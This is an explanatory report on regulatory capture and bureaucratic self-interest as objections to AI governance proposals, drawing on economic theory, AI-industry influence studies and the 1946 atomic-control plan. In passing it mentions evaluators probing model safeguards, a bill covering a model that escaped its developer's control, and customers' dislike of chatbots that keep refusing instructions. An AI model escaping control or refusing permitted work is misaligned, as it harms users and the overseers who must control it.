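# How self-interested officials and entrenched interests undermine AI governance proposals

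## How officials and interest groups bend public institutions

AI governance is the laws, agencies, treaties and company rules that governments and firms use to try to control how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Evaluators test these models by setting tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. They also try to get past a model's safeguards with prompts and watch for behaviour its developers did not intend. Some proposals would require such tests by law or create a public body to run them. Others would license developers, place the largest computing sites under an international agency, or give a company's board the right to stop a release.

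Each of these plans distributes formal power, which is what the rules let an actor do. Actual power is what an actor can do through money, force, information or organisation, and a plan may leave it almost untouched. A regulator with the legal right to halt a release may still depend on the developer for data, computing time and people who understand the model. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) gives an example from Ghana, where Prime Minister Kofi Busia agreed with the International Monetary Fund in December 1971 to devalue the currency by 44 percent. Busia had the formal power to do this, but the overvalued currency had been channelling resources to city dwellers whose support kept governments in office. Riots followed, and within two weeks of the announcement the army had seized power and reversed the devaluation.

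Economists and political scientists have spent decades studying how officials and interest groups bend public institutions, mostly in industries such as trucking, oil and banking. Critics of AI governance proposals draw heavily on this research, so this section explains its arguments and their weaknesses before the report discusses any AI case.

### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

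Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule that would cost five firms $200 million each and would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion, so the rule ought to pass. But if a campaign to kill it costs $50 million, any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $150 million ahead. The public could match that sum with 50 cents from each person, but no individual has a reason to contribute, because one contribution won't change the result and people who give nothing still get the $20 if the rule passes. Most people will never hear of the rule, since reading the bill would take an evening, and an evening is worth more than $20 to them.

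University of Chicago economist George Stigler built a general account of regulation on this imbalance in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). According to ProMarket (2021), a Chicago publication on business and politics, he took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise better than a scattered mass of consumers. Elections do little to correct the imbalance. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-financed enemies, and the people who mildly opposed each favour won't be grateful enough to keep that politician in office.

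The theory goes further than the example, in which the firms merely want to be left alone. Stigler held that industries generally want regulation and get it, because the state has a power to compel that no firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler's main case was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well. The refiners had good reason to prefer the quota, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new entrant. Airlines also benefited from regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American carriers, had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

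Stigler's evidence on trucking is striking. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, Stigler found stricter weight limits where railways made their money on the short hauls that trucks threatened, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. His second test, on how early each state licensed barbers, lawyers, dentists and eight other occupations, was much weaker: only nine of its 22 coefficients were statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust". A ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and that seems right. Some groups do have a stronger incentive to organise than others, but it doesn't follow that they nearly always win, and food safety and clean air laws are counterexamples.

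Stigler's warning to reformers still stands. Critics had long complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, favoured the railways. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers had to change the commission's political support and end the rewards commissioners received for serving the railways.

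Industries sometimes have allies who sincerely believe in the cause. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern as "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws in parts of the United States that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without lawful competition. The two groups did not need to meet for politicians to serve both by voting for Sunday closing. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to do so, and the bootleggers had money to support it.

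This pattern does not make the moral case false. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who revised Stigler's theory, allows that a rule can do good on balance and still shelter large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires proof that a new drug is safe and works, a big company can absorb the cost far more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, meant to make banks safer, pushed many small banks out of business in the same way. Compulsory testing of AI models could easily have that effect too. A large developer's support for a testing law is therefore poor evidence for or against the law.

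### What officials want

Stigler's theory is about firms, voters and politicians, and largely leaves out the people who staff the agency. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, focused on them in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, published the same year (1971). He assumed that officials want some mixture of pay, perks, standing, power and freedom of action. A larger budget helps with nearly all of these, so his model treats officials as if they wanted the largest budget they could get.

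Officials can get a large budget because they know what their work costs and the legislature does not. Suppose an agency's inspections cost $60,000 each. The first is worth $100,000 to legislators, and each additional one is worth $1,000 less than the one before. Legislators who knew the cost would stop at about 40 inspections, since any more would be worth less than they cost. The agency instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 inspections for $4.8 million. Legislators value the whole package at about that much, so they have no reason to refuse. But the last inspections are worth only about $20,000 each, and the loss on the second 40 cancels the gain from the first 40.

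The weak point is the assumption that agencies want to expand their power. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), a survey of this literature for lawyers, reports that researchers have found only mixed support for this assumption and that agencies do not seem to seek new territory routinely. Many officials care more about autonomy, their agency's reputation, or the mission that drew them to the job. An agency with those concerns may well turn down a new power that would bring controversy or a quarrel with another agency. For many years the FDA maintained that it had no authority over tobacco. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, in a dispute that the Supreme Court decided in 2007. The EPA case is weaker evidence because the White House also opposed such regulation at the time, and the agency's lawyers may have been expressing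 its wishes.

Gersen concludes that nobody knows what the typical official is trying to maximise. A large budget request is weak evidence of self-interest, because an official devoted to the public good would want money too. A narrower idea than Niskanen's is more useful. Bureaucratic self-interest means officials pursuing their own budget, territory, career or safety from blame in ways that depart from their agency's purpose. It can make an agency too timid as easily as too big. An official who approves a dangerous product may lose their career over it, while one who delays an approval for a year seldom does. In an agency where the complaints come from industry, the same wish to avoid blame pushes officials towards approval.

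### Agencies that their opponents help to design

Both theories so far take the agency's structure as given. In a 1989 chapter, which graduate students summarised in Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe asked where that structure comes from. His answer opens with the sentence "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." The groups that fight over whether to have an agency also fight over how it is organised, including those that lost the first fight.

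If the five firms in the earlier example could not stop the rule, they could still bargain over the agency that will enforce it, because the sponsors need some of the firms' votes in the legislature. The firms could ask for a formal cost study before every order, a right to submit evidence and to appeal, and a director whom politicians can replace. Each request sounds reasonable, but together they would let the firms delay any order for years, and each year of delay would reduce the $2 billion benefit.

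The winners damage the agency as well, for a different reason. They know that they will eventually lose an election, and that the next government will inherit the powers they create and may have opposite aims. This is the successor problem. So they write detailed mandates and rigid procedures into the statute, keep the number of political appointees low, and prefer professional staff who will resist interference. Moe argues that they would never choose such a structure on technical grounds. They give up flexibility that the agency will need so that their opponents cannot use it later. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, a later study, describes this insulation as a way for a policy to survive after its makers lose office, though it faults earlier work for neglecting how much their calculations vary.

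Presidents then add structures of their own, because voters hold them responsible for the whole government and they want control over it. Moe's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. Unions were unsure how long their influence would last, so they loaded the agency with clumsy mechanisms to force it to act. In return for compromising, business obtained a structure that split the agency's functions among several bodies. In Moe's account, the Environmental Protection Agency ended up as a mixture of congressional and presidential designs that matched nobody's idea of an effective organisation.

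The argument needs two qualifications. First, a right of appeal protects people from a bad agency as well as obstructing a good one, so its presence does not show that an opponent added it to do harm. Second, many agencies never go through the bargaining that Moe describes. By Howell and Lewis's (2002) count, presidents acting without Congress created more than half of the US agencies established since 1945. A president who creates an agency this way can avoid opponents' amendments, but the agency is then exposed to the successor problem, because a later president can often undo the founding order with another order.

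### Reforms that change who holds power

The bargaining Moe describes happens mostly before an agency starts work. Acemoglu and Robinson focus on how a reform later changes the strength of the groups around it. They argue that the balance of political power may rest on the distortions that economists usually advise governments to remove. A distortion is any arrangement that holds prices, wages or output away from their efficient level, and a textbook example is a trade union that pushes up its members' wages. The higher wages are also a large part of why workers join, and in many countries unions have been the main organised counterweight to employers and old elites. A government that curbs the union's power over wages will shrink its membership and so weaken that counterweight.

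They set the argument out in a model with two periods. In the first, a government has some freedom to choose a policy, x₁. In the second, the balance of power among interest groups, p₂, determines the policy x₂, and that balance depends partly on what the government chose in the first period. Writing W₁ and W₂ for the welfare of society in each period, the best first-period choice satisfies

W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) · (dx₂/dp₂) · (dp₂/dx₁) = 0.

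The first term is the gain today from pushing the reform a little further. An adviser who ignores politics looks only at that term and stops when it reaches zero. The second term is the welfare gained or lost later because the reform shifts power and so changes future policy. This term is negative if the reform strengthens a group that policy already favours too much. The government should then stop while some economic gains remain, or not begin the reform at all if the political damage is large enough.

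American banking is their most detailed case from a rich democracy, and they take most of it from the economist Simon Johnson and the lawyer James Kwak. After the Depression, US law kept banks from operating across state lines and separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Much of this made little economic sense, and researchers found that states' economies grew faster after they dropped some of the restrictions. Deregulation began modestly, ending fixed commissions on share trading in 1975 and limits on savings interest after 1980. Financial profits then rose by 800 percent in real terms between 1980 and 2005, compared with 250 percent for other businesses. The sector's campaign donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006, when the next largest donor, health care, gave $100 million. In the 1990s the banks obtained laws that let them operate nationwide and removed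 most of the remaining separation between ordinary and investment banking. They also avoided new rules on the mortgage-backed products that failed in 2007 and 2008.

This causal account is only suggestive. Finance also grew because of new products and new theories for pricing them, so the donations cannot establish how much of the industry's political strength came from the early reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson call their mechanisms "mainly illustrative". They advise governments to look hardest at reforms that enrich already dominant groups, not to leave distortions alone. This advice applies directly to AI governance proposals. A licensing scheme for AI developers might pass any cost-benefit test when enacted and still leave two or three licensed firms strong enough to write the next version. A reform can therefore create entrenched interests as well as face opposition from them. These are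 groups that gain from present arrangements and have the money, votes, expertise or office to defend them.

### When influence amounts to capture

Interests can bend an institution in so many ways that people can easily blame any disappointing rule on "capture", the usual word for this influence. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, though readers have associated it with the article ever since. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues from a study of 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents that people who fail to get what they want from a rulemaking are more likely to call it captured.

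Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a stricter standard. Regulatory capture, on their definition, is the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and toward a special interest, by that interest's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should be able to do three things:

- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in terms that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
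- show that policy moved away from it and toward the special interest;
- show that the interest meant to bring the move about, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Influence alone does not meet this standard. Suppose the five firms spend their $50 million and the legislature drops the rule. The charge of capture has a solid basis if the rule really would have brought the public $2 billion and cost the firms $1 billion, and the money plausibly turned the vote. But if the firms' lobbyists had correctly shown legislators that the benefit was $5 a person rather than $20, the public's gain would be only $500 million, half of the firms' loss, and dropping the rule would serve the public interest. The firms would have had just as much influence, but this would not be capture. And if the sponsors had already abandoned the rule over an unrelated budget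 dispute before the campaign began, the firms would not have caused the result, even though they wanted it and spent money to get it.

Carpenter and Moss make the same complaint about a letter that capture theorists have quoted for generations. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission would come round to the railways' way of thinking and would meanwhile satisfy the public's demand for supervision. The letter shows what one interested observer expected, but it contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the nearest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but they think even that case still lacks proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the shift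 in policy.

The standard has drawbacks, which its proponents admit. Firms rarely document their attempts to win over a regulator, so requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture. The standard is hardest to meet for what Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, calls cultural capture, in which officials who deal with an industry every day come to share its assumptions without noticing. The public interest is also hard to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This helps in judging whether an agency has drifted from its mandate, but not in deciding what the mandate should be, which is still disputed in much of AI policy.

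Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a wholly new regime, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and, in the book's conclusion, that strong capture is far rarer. The difference affects the remedy, because abolishing a weakly captured agency also ends whatever good it still does. They also describe corrosive capture, which Stigler's theory had little place for. In this form, the industry wants less regulation and gets it through weak enforcement, softened rules or a friendly higher authority that overrides stricter local law.

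Much institutional failure does not meet the definition of capture. An agency can decay because its officials protect their own territory, because its founders gave it too little money, or because a new government dislikes its purpose. Such decay counts as capture only if a special interest worked for it and helped cause it, even if some firm profited from it.

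## The objection that AI governance proposals ignore politics

Critics have turned these theories into a general objection to AI governance proposals. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proposal achieves its aim only if certain officials and firms act in a certain way.
2. Those officials and firms have other interests, and enough actual power to follow them.
3. The proposal gives them no sufficient reason to act as it requires.
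4. Therefore the proposal will fail.

A plan for an agency that would test frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones can describe the tests in great detail without explaining why the people involved would do their part. Developers would have to submit the same model they mean to sell. Testers would have to report bad results about companies that might one day hire them, and the agency's director would have to act on those results even against a firm with allies in government. Legislators would have to fund the work every year, including years when nothing went wrong.

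The first two premises hold for almost every law, including laws that work well. Income tax depends on people who would rather keep their money, and most of them pay because employers report their wages and evasion carries penalties. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a proposal does not give people enough reason to comply, and critics have to defend that claim separately for each proposal.

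*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what each of five American proposals needs in order to succeed. The proposals are OpenAI's 2023 statement of how it handles frontier risks, a framework from three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulating frontier models, a congressional framework on extreme risks, and SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. All five rely on companies to disclose information about how they develop AI. Four assume that government has the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four assume that there are outside auditors who can examine AI systems, although earlier research had found that auditors may lack independence and that audit standards may be poorly scoped.

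These are mostly assumptions about what people are able to do. Narayanan and colleagues say much less about whether people would want to do it, beyond noting that companies may lobby against regulation and that officials must give up other projects to pursue regulation. The objection applies well to two of the proposals. The congressional framework included no consequences for developers that violated it, and OpenAI's plan relied on a team, called Superalignment, that has since disbanded. But four of the five proposals called for some way to ensure compliance, and SB 1047 would have made developers liable for damage and protected employees who reported misconduct.

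Such measures give firms a reason to comply, provided that officials enforce them. Nothing on CSET's list of shared assumptions gives officials a comparable reason to do so. This may be partly because CSET asked more about ability than motive, and five proposals cannot represent the whole field. Still, the objection seems to apply more strongly to these plans' treatment of officials than to their treatment of firms.

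### Diluted, ineffective or misused

The word "fail" in the conclusion could mean three things. A critic may mean that opponents will weaken the proposal, perhaps by raising a threshold or cutting a budget, so that it achieves less than its supporters hoped. A critic may also mean that the proposal will have no effect, because firms will file the paperwork and carry on as before. The most serious prediction is that the proposal will create real power and somebody will misuse it. For instance, a hostile official could refuse a licence to a developer that had criticised the government.

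Free-market critics have recently made versions of the last two predictions. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering whether to require government approval of new AI models. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argued that mandatory vetting would probably add little security and do significant harm to innovation and competition. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, worries more about misuse. Its essay *Misalignment by design* warns that data centres, electricity supplies and communications networks could become choke points, which politicians would ration and subsidise according to their own priorities.

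Dilution is the easiest of these predictions to defend, since legislatures pass few laws as their sponsors wrote them. But the prospect that firms will weaken a rule is a poor reason to oppose it, because a weaker rule may still be worth having. By contrast, a rule with no effect wastes the money spent running it and may reassure a public that would otherwise have asked for something better, and misuse of a rule can leave people much worse off than they would have been without it.

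### Whose interests stand in the way

Critics also disagree about who will undermine governance proposals. Anton Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier* (2025), blames commercial and state interests for defeating most of the first wave of AI safety policy. Its advocates expected a few companies to build very powerful systems, and wanted governments to make sure that these systems stayed under control and pursued the goals people intended. But developers wanted to release products quickly, and their customers did not want a chatbot that kept refusing instructions. Governments wanted their own AI industries to compete abroad, and armed forces were likely to want models that would not refuse military work. Leicht adds that most people are often indifferent to AI policy, so small interest groups negotiate it among themselves.

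The diagnosis is plausible, but Leicht does not trace the defeat of any particular bill to these interests. Later in 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, so that proposal seems to have been weakened rather than defeated. His argument is more original when he applies it to proposals he likes, such as several newer plans to spread control of AI among many people instead of relying on a few well-supervised companies. Leicht expects developers to resist these plans because they see more profit in systems that work without people, and officials because they would lose ways to intervene.

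In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) worries less about lobbying by technology companies than about lobbying by groups whose work AI could replace or cheapen, including schools and universities, the healthcare industry, lawyers, financial firms and the media. He accepts that regulators of complex technologies tend to defer to the firms they oversee, but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. A central AI regulator would give the groups threatened by AI a single place to press for restrictions. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with licensed professionals' work, which would protect professional incomes whether or not it made anyone safer.

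Ball wants legislatures to settle these conflicts in the open, instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency. But his example of a review requirement comes from a Nevada Senate bill, which suggests that the professions could seek protection in legislatures just as well. State laws also created the occupational licences that Stigler studied. Ball's argument works better as a warning about an agency's scope. A regulator with authority over every use of AI would attract every threatened profession, while one limited to catastrophic risks could offer them much less.

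Ball's evidence on funding is stronger, and it does not depend on lobbying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the limits on exporting advanced AI chips that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. Although those limits often had support from both parties, Congress gave the bureau too little money to enforce them properly, and the bureau's staff worked with outdated computer systems. Ball infers that Congress might also underfund an AI regulator, even one that both parties wanted. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, however, urge Congress to establish an AI agency. They argue that the government has relied for too long on laws written for other purposes and industries.

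The columnist Timothy Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that the large AI companies do not need to capture rules that somebody else made, because big business is already the "father of the regulations". He made a related point a week earlier in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*.

He may have in mind proposals like a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) says the company was offering the draft to federal lawmakers in October 2026. According to a Politico report that Merchant quotes, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have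 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Authorship like this would partly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because it shows a firm deliberately trying to shape policy. But it does not show that the rule departs from the public interest. A developer might draft a good rule, since it knows its technology better than most legislators' staff do.

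### What interviews and news articles can show

Two studies have tried to describe the AI industry's influence systematically. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways firms might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

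| Channel of influence | What firms do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which risks and which kinds of rule policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research, or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or publicise only favourable ones | 9 |
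| Status | Benefit from deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content or host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

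Five other channels, including the movement of staff between government and industry, each came up in three to six interviews. A former congressional staffer described a subtle form of agenda-setting in which companies like to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating the armed forces about their own statistics. An official who accepts those terms has little chance of winning, even if the company makes no false claims.

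The counts measure how many experts thought a channel important, not how often firms used it or whether it changed a decision. The prepared list may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues asked only about the AI industry, so their results cannot be used to test Ball's prediction about doctors, lawyers and teachers. Most interviewees did not believe the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about how much influence it had.

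Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage instead. They listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerated claims about technology, and looked for them in 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances of the patterns. The most common kinds were efforts to shape public debate and cases in which companies broke existing law or stretched its meaning. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

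These totals depend heavily on the choice of articles and on who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Two team members read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then agreed on one set of labels through discussion, but another team might have chosen different ones.

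Several of the patterns also do not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve a penalty, but it has not steered a regulator by doing so, and a minister who repeats an industry's argument may simply find it convincing.

Neither study can show that firms changed a policy. Birhane and colleagues say their results do not establish causal effects on regulation, although the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* opens with the claim that AI companies influence policy with techniques like those of the tobacco industry. To find an effect, researchers would have to follow particular provisions through successive drafts, compare the changes with what firms had asked for and when, and look for similar provisions that firms had left alone. The two studies do support the second premise, that firms have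 interests of their own and the means to pursue them. Detailed case histories would be needed to determine whether governance proposals fail as a result.

### Too little regulation, or rules that shield incumbents

Critics who agree that AI firms have too much influence often fear opposite results. Most experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected capture to produce weak rules or none. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

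Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation to limit competition. One said AI developers were not yet seeking such regulation because they had not commercialised their products, an explanation that no longer holds. Another thought the idea made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the expense already keeps most newcomers out.

Other critics expect large firms to use strict rules against their rivals. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Merchant, by contrast, dismisses Anthropic's own bill as a self-serving "bad joke". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,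 responded to the charge of protectionism by saying that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue below a set level.

Evidence about who pays would help decide between these fears. Suppose compulsory testing costs every developer $10 million a year, which is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million. If large firms want protection from competitors, they should favour strict tests and oppose exemptions for smaller companies. If they mainly want to be left alone, they should ask for higher thresholds, later deadlines and voluntary codes that lighten their own burden. Their requests in private meetings are better evidence than their public statements, since Wei and colleagues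 report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Once a law takes effect, researchers could count how many new developers enter the market and check whether the largest ones have changed their conduct.

A rule can be too weak to make the leading AI developers safer and still costly enough for their competitors to protect the leaders' position. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do. They would then spend little to comply, while competitors would have to spend more to catch up. To detect such a rule, one would need to compare its requirements with a record of the leading firms' practices from before it took effect.

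### Compared with what?

Critics who want less regulation usually favour leaving AI to existing law or to the companies. But if the objection that proposals ignore politics defeats regulation, it also defeats self-regulation, which works only if the people running the firms act as planned, even when their profits are at stake. OpenAI's plan to rely on its Superalignment team was a form of self-regulation, and the company later disbanded the team.

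The question has become more pressing since October 2026, when VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. Private regulators are also vulnerable. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a market for them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), but concede that such regulators might help their paying customers cheat on the government's goals.

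This reply refutes the argument that, because officials and firms will bend this rule, the matter should be left to the firms. It is less effective against the fear that officials will misuse their powers, because neither a voluntary code nor inaction gives a hostile official new power to refuse licences. Someone whose main fear is misuse can accept that self-regulation will disappoint and still prefer it.

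In a 1969 article, *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint*, the economist Harold Demsetz criticised economists who found a flaw in a market and concluded that the government should step in. He called this the "nirvana" approach, because it compared a real arrangement with an ideal one, and argued that economists should compare arrangements that could actually exist. By the same reasoning, critics of an AI agency should not compare it with a market in which developers always take enough care, and supporters should not compare today's developers with an agency whose staff are never timid or short of money. Demsetz also partly supports the critics, because one of the mistakes he listed was to assume that people could be different from how they are, and critics accuse governance proposals of the same mistake.

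Invented figures can illustrate such a comparison. Suppose the safety rule in the earlier example has a 20 percent chance of working as planned, for a net gain of $1 billion; a 50 percent chance of being diluted, for a gain of $300 million; a 20 percent chance of having no effect, which would waste $100 million; and a 10 percent chance of being misused, which would do $2 billion of harm. The rule is then worth $130 million on average, so it is better than doing nothing even though it will probably not work as planned. If the chance of misuse were 20 percent and the chance of no effect 10 percent, the average would be a loss of $60 million. A critic who says only that the rule "will fail" has left out the most important estimate, the chance of misuse.

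### Political will and accusations of capture

Officials who lack sufficient reason to act one year may have it the next. Narayanan and colleagues count political will as part of what determines whether officials can carry out their tasks, and Leicht advises reformers to build it. He wants supporters of the newer proposals to win over parties and unions, and to demonstrate small successes before asking for large changes. Stigler had given reformers similar advice.

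Political support can shift quickly in either direction. Lyons called the White House's interest in vetting models a stunning reversal for an administration that had championed AI development. The AI Now Institute describes an equally swift change in the government's position after 2023, when fears of extreme risks had dominated the debate. One favourable year therefore does not answer the objection, because the agency will still need a budget and a willing director after support fades.

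Opponents of a rule can also use the charge of capture against it. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that the White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks blamed the company for state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Ball has since faced a similar charge. In 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, urged Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, presented the idea in *The Federal AI Moat* as regulatory capture that Anthropic was promoting.

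Wei and colleagues question whether companies are sincere when they make accusations of regulatory capture to serve their own interests, which fits Yackee's findings on the FDA. They also warn that early accusations can be counterproductive, citing Adler's 2021 study of Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire industry.

An accusation can be true even if the accuser benefits from making it, but Sacks's would still have to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Part of his accusation is easy to check, because a state law that exempts small developers can do little direct damage to the start-ups it exempts.

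## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

Proposals for an international AI agency have a well-known predecessor. In 1946 the United States offered to hand the most dangerous parts of atomic energy, and eventually its own bombs, to an international authority. Ten of the twelve governments on the United Nations commission that debated the offer voted for it, but the authority was never created.

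In December 1945, four months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin agreed that a UN commission should study how to control atomic energy. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, needed a US position for the commission. He formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, chaired the consultants, and three of the others were business executives. The fifth, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. He taught the others the physics and wrote much of their report. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

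### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants began with the obvious scheme, in which every country would renounce atomic weapons and admit inspectors, but unanimously abandoned it. Power and bomb programmes use the same mines, refineries and reactors through most of the process, so an inspector who found a reactor would still have to work out what its operators meant to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank as well as check the accounts and gauges.

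The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also argued that an inspection agency would struggle to recruit capable staff. Inspectors would need to understand a plant as well as its operators did, but people with that ability would rarely choose a career of auditing others and looking for bad faith. An agency that did only police work would fall behind the science and might not recognise a new kind of factory. Host governments might bribe or threaten its staff. Each country would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

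The consultants proposed forbidding the dangerous work to everyone except one international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also operate the plants that made fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run safer kinds of reactor under licence. The consultants expected the Authority's work to attract able people whom a police force could not recruit.

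Inspectors could detect cheating early because they would not need to prove intent. Suppose the Authority's geologists found an unfamiliar uranium mine. If countries were free to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to follow the ore, perhaps for years, to learn whether any of it went into a bomb. If only the Authority could mine uranium, the mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". The approach could work only because every bomb and reactor needed uranium, which had few other uses.

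Other countries would also need time to respond. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from a licensed power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. The Authority's own plants were more dangerous, so it would spread them among countries to stop any one country from gaining a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its soil.

The licensed reactors depended on "denaturing", mixing the fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless in a bomb. The consultants conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse this. Doubts spread quickly, and in April the State Department issued a press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), about a review by leading scientists from the bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the episode for lessons on governing AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and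 concluded that the plan had gambled on a speculative technical fix that did not work.

The consultants thought harder than most planners about why an agency's staff would do their jobs well. They said much less about why other governments would agree to the plan, and left that question to the UN commission.

### Baruch's additions

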